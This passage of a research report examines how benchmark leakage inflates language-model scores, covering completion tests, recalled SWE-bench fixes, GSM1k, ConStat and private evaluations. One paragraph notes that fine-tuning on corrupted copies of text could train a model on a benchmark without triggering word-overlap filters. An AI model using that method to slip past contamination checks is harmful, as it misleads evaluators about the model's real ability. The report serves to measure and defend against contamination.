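| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each question, and 72.2% when given the whole question. On LiveMathBench, it correctly answered only 2% when given the first 60%.

These results changed how researchers interpreted some surprising reinforcement-learning experiments. Several groups had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by training it with random or incorrect rewards, which should not teach a model mathematics. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not on Llama. Either the Qwen model was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped, or the training made it better at retrieving memorised answers.

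To test the memorisation explanation, the researchers trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with random numbers. Only rewarding correct answers produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance. These results favour memorisation, although the new problems also differ from MATH-500 problems in type, since they are long calculations with decimal answers.

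Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the limit that GRPO, the training method, places on how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% and a token starts at 85%, its lower limit is 68% and its upper limit is 102%, so only the lower one can restrict it. Random rewards therefore tend to push confident tokens upwards, and memorised answers consist largely of confident tokens.

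Some of the apparent improvement came from the prompt format. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat template and 72.2% without it. Training that only taught the model to handle the template would therefore look like a gain of more than 20 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence of memorisation. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave rising probabilities to MATH-500 answers but falling probabilities to the full text of the problems and answers. This split did not appear on LiveMathBench or in Llama. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recommends including a contamination check in a minimum standard for reporting such gains, and treating scores on contaminated tests as measures of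 memorisation, not as evidence of reasoning.

### False positives from short endings

A model can exactly complete some test questions without having trained on the test. In the tables that Wu and colleagues published, Llama 3.1 8B exactly completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of each question, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five, though both models were released before the competition.

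Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often such errors occur. Anand audited seven open-weight models on MATH-500, using the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 as clean controls. All seven models predate the 2026 problems, but only four predate the 2025 problems, and *MathArena* had found earlier versions of some 2025 problems online. Anand therefore also reported results for 2026 alone.

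The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems for which models given the first 60% of the problem produced a completion with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75. The problems are grouped by the number of missing words.

| Model | 8 or fewer | 9–14 | 15–24 | 25 or more | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
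| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.6 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

Depending on the model, 49% to 73% of flags came from problems with eight or fewer words missing. Those flags may still be correct, since a memorised ending is also easier to reproduce when it is short. The AIME controls give better evidence. Across all seven models, exact match produced no false positives when the prefix was 40% or 60% of the problem. At 80%, it flagged 8.6% of the cases, or 6.2% on AIME 2026 alone. AIME problems often end with a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is missing at 80%.

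ROUGE-L did worse, with false positives in 2.1% of cases at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate was 6.7% at 60%. Exact match had no false positives, which is reassuring, but this result is less precise than Anand's 95% interval of 0 to 0.9% suggests, because the 420 pairs of models and problems behind it involve only 60 different problems.

To find how many of the flags on MATH-500 were caused by stock phrases, Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. Stock phrases accounted for 21% of the 384 flags, below the 30% that Anand had predicted before running the experiment. More often, the beginning of a problem made its ending predictable, for example when the last words repeated a quantity that the problem had already defined.

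#### Comparing models from different families

If the ending of a problem is predictable, models from other families should be able to complete it too. Anand therefore counted a flag as specific to a model only if that model's ROUGE-L was at least 0.75 and the median for models from other families was below 0.5.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary flag rate rose from 13.0% to 22.6% to 35.8% as the prefix grew from 40% to 80%, while the specific rate barely changed, at 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0%. The specific rate was between 3.6% and 6.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and never exceeded 3.4% for the other five models. This is good evidence that the Qwen2.5 models recalled something that the others did not.

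The comparison can also hide leakage. If every family trained on a famous question and can recite it, no flag on that question will count as specific. A low specific rate on an old benchmark might therefore mean only that the model memorised no more of it than its competitors did.

Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words for it to complete, and scoring by exact match rather than ROUGE-L. With a 60% prefix, 340 of the 500 MATH-500 problems have fewer than 15 words left, so only 160 can be used.

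### Reciting text that was not in the training data

A model can also produce a long completion after training only on text that resembles the test question. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and looked for 50-token passages whose second half each model could produce from the first. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

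The researchers traced a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of each in the data. Some came from web templates. One genealogy site used the same sentences on thousands of pages and changed only the surname, so a model could learn from some pages how to complete one it had not seen. When the researchers also deleted passages sharing any run of five tokens with the originals, which removed nearly a third of the training text, the share fell to about 1%. Most of what remained consisted of patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

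Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a text from damaged copies. They took a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and created up to 2,000 versions of it, each with about half of the tokens replaced at random. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could write out the original. Someone could use this method to train a model on a benchmark without triggering a word-overlap filter.

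If a model is given only the start of a benchmark question and reproduces a long, unpredictable remainder exactly, it must have trained on that question or something very close to it. This doesn't show that the benchmark file itself was in the training data, or how much the exposure raised the score.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that completions are good evidence when the evaluator compares them with matched text the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. With ten tokens missing, the model completed 7.54% of the old passages and an estimated 1.84% of unseen ones. With 50 tokens missing, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

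Their method sets a threshold from the scores of the clean controls, so the number of controls limits its precision, just as the number of shuffles limits the precision of the order test. With the 30 problems from a single AIME as controls, the lowest false-positive rate it could guarantee is about 3%.

### Exposed models that recite little or nothing

Post-training can make a model less likely to recite a test it has already seen. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the problems exactly, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed 7.4%. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the figures were 32.0% and 5.8%. One possible reason is that chat models learn to answer questions and may start solving a problem before they finish writing it. Evaluators should therefore also test the base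 model if the developer has released it.

Distilled models show a similar gap. The R1-Distill models in Anand's audit are Qwen2.5-Math bases fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed more than half of MATH-500 exactly, but the specific flag rates for the two distilled models were 0.2% to 3.4%. They may have kept the benefit of the leaked questions while losing the ability to recite them. Anand calls the result consistent with a false negative but not proof of one. Distillation might have removed the benefit too, and nobody outside the company can check the original training data.

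Public training data allows a more direct but still approximate check. Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark matches from the later stages of training but not from pretraining. No searchable index of Olmo 3's corpus was available, so Anand searched the training data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, and a public web corpus, DCLM-baseline. Of the 346 MATH-500 problems long enough for the search, 183 shared a 15-word passage with the OLMo 2 data and 28 shared one with DCLM-baseline.

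Olmo 3's flags did not follow this pattern. The test flagged one of the 28 problems found in DCLM-baseline and 16 of the 163 found in neither corpus. If the flags reflected recall, the first group should have had the higher rate. The first group is small, and neither corpus is Olmo 3's own training data, but the flagged endings seem more likely to have been predictable than memorised.

Yan and colleagues ran a completion test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found no sign that it had memorised the benchmarks. Together with the corpus search, this suggests that a completion test can miss known exposure. However, the passages Anand found typically occurred only three times in the data, so the model may have retained too little to raise its score.

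Greedy decoding also misses weaker memorisation. A model might give the correct continuation a far higher probability than it would give unseen text, but choose a different word early on and never return to the original. Cooper and colleagues measured this for Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author as a control. By their measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The probability of the missing words is therefore still worth checking after a failed recitation.

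### Remembered fixes on SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench Verified task gives the model a problem report from an open-source Python project and requires a change to the code. Evaluators look for leakage by asking models to recall the original programmer's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an investigation. OpenAI created this 500-task version of SWE-bench in 2024, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

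OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the fix and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. One model judged how much new information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI staff then reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 received part of a task description, which said that Django, a web framework, should not query the database when a username is missing. It produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that that part did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix in the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted the deleted code and the comment above it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced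 details of the task's description and a one-character change to the rule for valid usernames.

The Astropy comment is especially convincing because a programmer could have worded it in many ways. Short fixes are easier to work out from a description, much as a model can guess a short ending in a completion test. OpenAI does not report how many tasks produced strong evidence. It ran the same process on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases, in which no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

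*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on models including DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which is open-weight. The researchers revealed each task description in stages and asked human experts to check whether the model produced details it had not yet been given. For every model, the experts found evidence of recall on more than 65% of tasks. But this includes cases where a model only named the affected file or function, which it might infer from general knowledge of the project. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. The paper reports no comparison with unseen tasks for this experiment, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

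#### Faulty tests

OpenAI's other objection to SWE-bench Verified is that some of its tasks are flawed, a problem unrelated to training data. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention. One task described a single repair to a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

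Tests that check for requirements not explicitly stated in the task description lower the scores of models that solve the stated problem correctly. They also increase the advantage from leakage, because a model that remembers the original fix may know the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

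OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its reasons this time were unclear instructions and faulty tests, not leakage. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark. Outsiders therefore cannot use its reviews to remove the faulty tasks and recalculate a model's score.

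## Comparing scores on old and new questions

Detectors test whether a model was exposed to the benchmark questions, but an evaluator usually wants to know whether its score is too high. It is more direct to give the model new questions of the same kind and see whether its score falls. The evaluator needs only the model's answers and doesn't have to know how the old questions might have leaked.

An evaluator can write new questions after the model's release or use ones that somebody has kept private. The evaluator can also alter old questions so that a remembered answer is wrong. If the tank problem is changed so that the tank holds 180 litres and the hose adds 5 litres a minute, the answer becomes 18, and a model that recites the original answer, 20, gets it wrong.

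The new questions may also be harder than the old ones, which would lower the score of a model that had never seen either set. Most of the work in this approach is determining how much of the gap between the two scores comes from harder questions and how much from leakage inflating the old score.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), at the data company Scale AI, published an early and influential example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitates GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check, and the team kept the 1,205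 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size.

Three tests checked how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. But models that old can solve very few of these problems, so their similar scores are weak evidence that the sets are equally hard, and 14 people are too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty.

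The results cover models from 2024 and earlier. The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 points. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop. The researchers doubt that Mistral kept GSM8K out of the training data for only its largest model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

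Leakage probably explains only part of the drops. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities to the GSM8K test text, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test text a relatively low probability. The researchers suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. Either practice can raise a model's GSM8K score more than its score on new problems, even if no test item leaked.

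### Allowing for difficulty

A reference model that is older than the benchmark can show how much harder the new questions are, because leakage cannot have raised its score on the old ones. The evaluator subtracts its drop from the suspect model's drop. Statisticians call the result a difference in differences:

$$D = (S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}}) - (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}})$$

Here $S$ is the suspect model's score and $R$ is the reference model's. Suppose that both models answer 500 old questions and 100 new ones:

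| Model | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Reference | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

The suspect model's excess drop is 5 points. If the four scores come from independent samples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.073$$

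The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −9 to 19 points. The result is therefore compatible with no inflation and with inflation of about 19 points.

Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 100 new questions. With 500 new questions and the same scores, the interval would run from about −3 to 13. Even with unlimited new questions, the interval would barely include zero, because having only 500 old questions also adds uncertainty. Excluding zero would take about 1,320 questions of each kind. The evaluator would need about 2,700 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess drop of 5 points.

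Pairing the two models' results by question makes the estimate more precise without adding questions, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. The evaluator records the difference between the models' results on each question, then compares the average difference on old and new questions. If the reference model succeeds where the suspect model fails on only 5% of the questions in each set, the interval shrinks to about −5 to 15, and around 750 questions of each kind would exclude zero. This method requires each model's result on every question, not just its total score. If each new question is an altered version of an old one, pairing the two versions can remove some of the remaining variation.

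More questions do not help if the reference model's drop poorly predicts the suspect's expected drop. The formula assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, but the stronger model might lose fewer. If both models' odds of success fell by the same factor, the suspect would be expected to drop from 80% to 76.5%, and its excess drop would be 6.5 points instead of 5. A reference model as strong as the suspect would avoid this problem, but one that is older than the benchmark is hard to find.

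### ConStat

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) replaces the single reference model with a group. It ranks the reference models' scores on the old benchmark and on a comparison set, then fits a smooth curve linking the scores at each rank. The curve converts any score on the comparison set into an expected score on the old benchmark. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, so its expected score on the old benchmark is 37%. It actually scores 72%, 35 points more than expected. Resampling both the questions and the reference models shows how uncertain that difference is.

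The comparison set can consist of reworded versions of the old questions, new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same ability. In each case, the researchers define contamination as performance that does not carry over to the comparison set, whatever the cause, so their definition is closer to score inflation than to exposure to the test questions.

The researchers tested ConStat by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on benchmark questions under many different settings, which produced 61 usable models. ConStat detected 98% of these models when the comparison set consisted of newly generated questions. With reworded questions, it detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording. Its estimates closely matched the true effects, which the researchers defined as the gap between scores on the half of the benchmark used in training and scores on the other half. This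 definition would exclude any gain shared by both halves.

The ConStat paper also tested models from 2024 and earlier, using new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo. It estimated that Mistral 7B scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K and that Llama 3 70B scored about 7 points too high on ARC, a science test. For Yi-34B, the excess was about 6 points on both ARC and HellaSwag. The Mistral result agrees with GSM1k, even though people wrote the GSM1k questions.

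None of the 20 reference models was guaranteed to be uncontaminated. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each one against the others and removed Mistral 7B, but kept Llama 3 70B despite signs of contamination. They acknowledge that ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so if leakage has raised every model's score by 8 points, no model will stand out. This limitation matters less for choosing between models than for estimating how often a model will be right.

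### Inflation that carries over to new questions

In the earlier formula, $A + qg + (1-q)h$, leakage adds an average of $g$ points on the exposed share $q$ of the old test and $h$ points on the rest. If new questions in the same format are equally hard and also gain $h$ points, the expected score on them is $A + h$. The drop from old to new is then

$$[A + qg + (1-q)h] - [A + h] = q(g - h)$$

The comparison misses any gain that the old and new questions share. For Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on reworded MuSR mysteries, the gains reported earlier imply a drop of less than 2 points from old to new questions, although the leaked material raised the score by about 11.6 points. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls gains "shallow generalization" when they extend to unseen questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

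The same could happen with GSM1k. Its close match to GSM8K makes the comparison fair, but a model trained on many reworded GSM8K problems might do well on both sets. A small drop from GSM8K to GSM1k is good evidence that the model is not just reciting answers, but weaker evidence that it would do as well on arithmetic problems in another style.

A different benchmark for the same ability would expose more of this inflation, but it would also introduce differences unrelated to leakage. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points. They suspect this was mainly because models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer MathQA questions immediately. An evaluator with the resources should therefore use both kinds of comparison. An excess drop on closely matched questions is hard to explain by a difference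 in skills, but a drop that appears only on a different benchmark could come from that or from leakage.

### How the questions are made

Some evaluators compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treat lower accuracy on the newer questions as a sign that the older ones leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that the result depends on how the questions are made.

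OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the paper-based questions mentioned earlier by turning theorems into multi-step problems. Eight models averaged 2.2 points higher accuracy on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers. The researchers then blanked out important terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. Accuracy on these questions was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On fill-in-the-blank questions from an earlier collection of papers, the accuracy of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cutoff.

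The smallest of these falls could easily be chance, but the researchers found a similar pattern in programming. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on LiveCodeBench problems published after their cutoffs, but no longer clearly did so after o4-mini rewrote the problem statements without changing the solutions. Rewriting had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions about news events, where GPT-4o-mini's fall shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0. A model can also be expected to do worse on events after its cutoff, since its training data may not cover them.

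The researchers tested whether the problems written by o4-mini could hide known exposure, using 40 papers from OLMo 2's public training data. They ranked the papers among 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's answer. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the multi-step problems. The researchers therefore warn that stable accuracy across the cutoff does not show that a model is uncontaminated.

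This warning is about whether a model has seen the source, not whether its score is inflated. Rewritten questions may measure ability better than the originals if having seen the source no longer helps the model. But rewriting can change how hard a question is, and difficulty can also change over time. The researchers suggest that accuracy may have risen after the cutoff because recent papers contain more trivial results. Because old and new questions may differ in difficulty, comparisons across a cutoff need a reference model, as GSM1k does.

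### DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests

The most relevant recent evidence on open-weight models is a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US standards agency NIST. The evaluation included tests the public cannot see. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used its "semi-private" portion, which a limited number of third parties may have seen.

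| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
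| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32%, estimated from a subset | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same average score on the six public tests of science, mathematics and software, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 16 points lower on PortBench and 17 points lower on ARC-AGI-2. In DeepSeek's own results, the model is roughly level with leading American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly.

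Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a similar pattern for another open-weight model. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41.7% on PortBench.

#### Leakage, tuning or different skills

Leakage plausibly explains part of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower score on PortBench, since Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v4-Flash, another model in the V4 family, could recall details of SWE-Bench Verified fixes. But closed models also score lower on PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 32 points lower for GPT-5.4 mini, 19 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro's excess drop is therefore −2, 11 or 27 points, depending on the reference model. All three reference models are newer than SWE-Bench Verified and may have been trained on it too, so none of these figures is an estimate of leakage.

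The sampling error is also large. CAISI gives a standard error of 5.4 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench score. GLM-5.2's excess drop relative to Claude Opus 4.8 is about 7 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 20 if the scores are independent.

Some of the contrast comes from how hard the tests are. On CAISI's ability scale, a model rated 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a task, and Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tripling the odds would raise a score of 44% to 70%, but a score of 90% only to 96%, so the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap on an easy test. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the contrast. On SWE-Bench Verified, tripling the odds would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's 74% to about 90%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 79%. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore does better on that test than its overall rating would suggest.

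The developer may also have tuned the model toward well-known tests without training on their questions. CAISI mainly compared results on tests that DeepSeek had reported with results on tests it had not. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 14 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on one of the unreported tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though that test is public. This gap fits tuning toward the reported tests at least as well as it fits leakage.

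But DeepSeek V4 Pro may simply be better at science questions than at long programming or cybersecurity tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that open-weight models can trail badly on public tests. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark built around 41 real browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

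Open-weight models sometimes do well on unpublished questions. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 (83.5% accuracy) and GLM 5, came third and fourth of 20 models on the Financial Touchstone questions. This is evidence against the idea that open-weight models' scores generally collapse on new material, but it is little evidence about programming, because the test mostly involves finding figures in a supplied passage.

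CAISI's results are good evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on the tests its developer reported overstate how well the model does elsewhere, but they do not show how much of the difference is due to leakage. Measuring that would require new tasks much more like those in SWE-Bench Verified, and a reference model that could not have trained on the original tasks.

#### Trusting a test that outsiders cannot see

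Critics of private tests say that outsiders cannot check the questions or the scoring. This is a serious problem, since OpenAI found major faults in SWE-bench Verified only after engineers reviewed individual tasks. CAISI says a PortBench score is the highest percentage of hidden test cases that a rewritten program passes. It has promised a fuller description, but until it publishes one, readers have to trust that the hidden test cases are fair.

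Faulty questions would distort the comparison less if they affected every model equally. CAISI used the same agent software and token budgets for all the models, but even a reasonable set-up can suit one model better than another. For example, scores on CAISI's mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI did not use a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

A private test may also be less private for some models than for others. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so their developers did not receive the questions. It tested the closed models through online services, which did receive them. If a closed model's developer had trained on those questions, the gap between open and closed models would look too large. Nothing in CAISI's reports suggests this happened.

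The GSM1k team's partial solution was to publish 50 sample problems and commit to releasing the full set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. This would keep the test private while it was most useful and eventually let outsiders check the questions. The team also kept a few finished problems out of the test, in case the others leaked through the online services.

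### Private benchmarks also saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) seems to cast doubt on the value of private tests. The researchers examined 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They concluded that keeping a test private is not enough to prevent saturation.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. The researchers measured this by dividing the gap between the first and fifth best scores by its estimated standard error, $R$, and then computing

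$$\text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when the top scores are nearly the same. The top five models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

The comparison of public and private benchmarks is weak because only four of the 60 were private. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share of saturated private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Private benchmarks could saturate much more or much less often than public ones, and a sample this small would probably not show it. The study also measured each benchmark's saturation at one point in time, so it did not directly observe how fast any of them became saturated.

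Saturation and leakage can occur independently. If the five best models can all solve 98% of a private test without having seen its questions, the test is saturated but none of the scores is inflated. If only one developer trains on a public test, its model's inflated score may be far above the others, leaving the test unsaturated. LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions to limit contamination, had a saturation index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the models had reached a temporary plateau rather than mastered the test.

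A benchmark's age and its number of questions were the factors most consistently associated with saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula produces a lower index when more questions reduce the standard error. The finding still matters for private tests. Keeping questions secret can prevent leakage, but a test with too few questions, or questions that are too easy, will not show which of two good models is better.

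## What a negative result rules out

Without well-matched new questions and a fair reference model, an evaluator can't properly compare scores on old and new questions, and may have only a detector's negative result. Either the model never trained on the test, or it did and the detector was too weak to detect it. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs an estimate of how much exposure to the test the detector would probably have detected.

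The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing how the detector scores questions the model has trained on, and outsiders rarely know which questions those are.

### The smallest detectable share

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, treat a benchmark as a mixture in which the model has trained on a share $\alpha$ of the items and not on the rest. A detector gives each item a score, such as its loss, and the average score differs between exposed and clean items. They call the size of this difference, measured in standard deviations, the efficacy:

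$$e = \frac{|\text{average score of exposed items} - \text{average score of clean items}|}{\text{standard deviation of clean items' scores}}$$

An efficacy of $e = 0.5$ is too small to identify single exposed items, because the scores of exposed and unexposed items overlap heavily, but it can be detected in an average. If a share $\alpha$ of the items was exposed, the average score of the whole test shifts by $\alpha e$ standard deviations. The standard error of an average over $m$ items is $1/\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations, so the shift is $\alpha e\sqrt{m}$ standard errors.

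For a 5% false-positive rate, the evaluator sets the threshold 1.645 standard errors from the clean average. A contaminated test will cross it 80% of the time if its expected average lies another 0.841 standard errors beyond. The two add up to 2.486, so the smallest share that the detector can find with 80% power is

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

For the university group's 500 problems, the formula gives 22%, or about 111 problems, at an efficacy of 0.5. At an efficacy of 0.1 it gives 111%, which is impossible, because the detector would miss the leakage about 28% of the time even if the model had trained on all 500 problems. For a test of 30 problems, the length of one AIME, the formula gives 91% at an efficacy of 0.5.

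Halving the smallest detectable share takes four times as many separate questions. Five sampled answers to one question, or five near-copies of it, count as one question.

A negative result with an $\alpha_{\min}$ of 22% does not prove that the exposed share is below 22%, because a share of exactly 22% would still give a negative result in one run out of five. At a share of 29%, one run in twenty would be negative. The average score is more informative than the verdict. If the model scores the same on the 500 problems as on clean ones, the 95% upper limit on the exposed share is about 15%. If the result falls just short of the threshold, the limit is 29%.

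All these figures assume that the evaluator knows the clean average exactly. In practice, the evaluator estimates it from $n$ clean controls, and Shihab and colleagues then replace $m$ with

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1/m + 1/n}$$

The 22% rises to 39% with 250 clean problems, and to 93% when the only controls are the 30 problems of a new AIME. In the AIME case, adding problems to the suspect test would barely lower the figure.

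#### Realistic efficacies

Efficacy depends heavily on how often the model saw each item. Wei and colleagues measured how well common detector scores separated the MMLU questions planted in the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model from others held out at random. They reported AUCs, which convert to efficacies if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

$$e = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

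Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The table uses this conversion to give the smallest detectable share of a 500-question test.

| Copies of each question | Loss: AUC | Loss: efficacy | Loss: smallest share | Min-K%++: AUC | Min-K%++: efficacy | Min-K%++: smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.10 | Above 100% | 0.580 | 0.29 | 39% |
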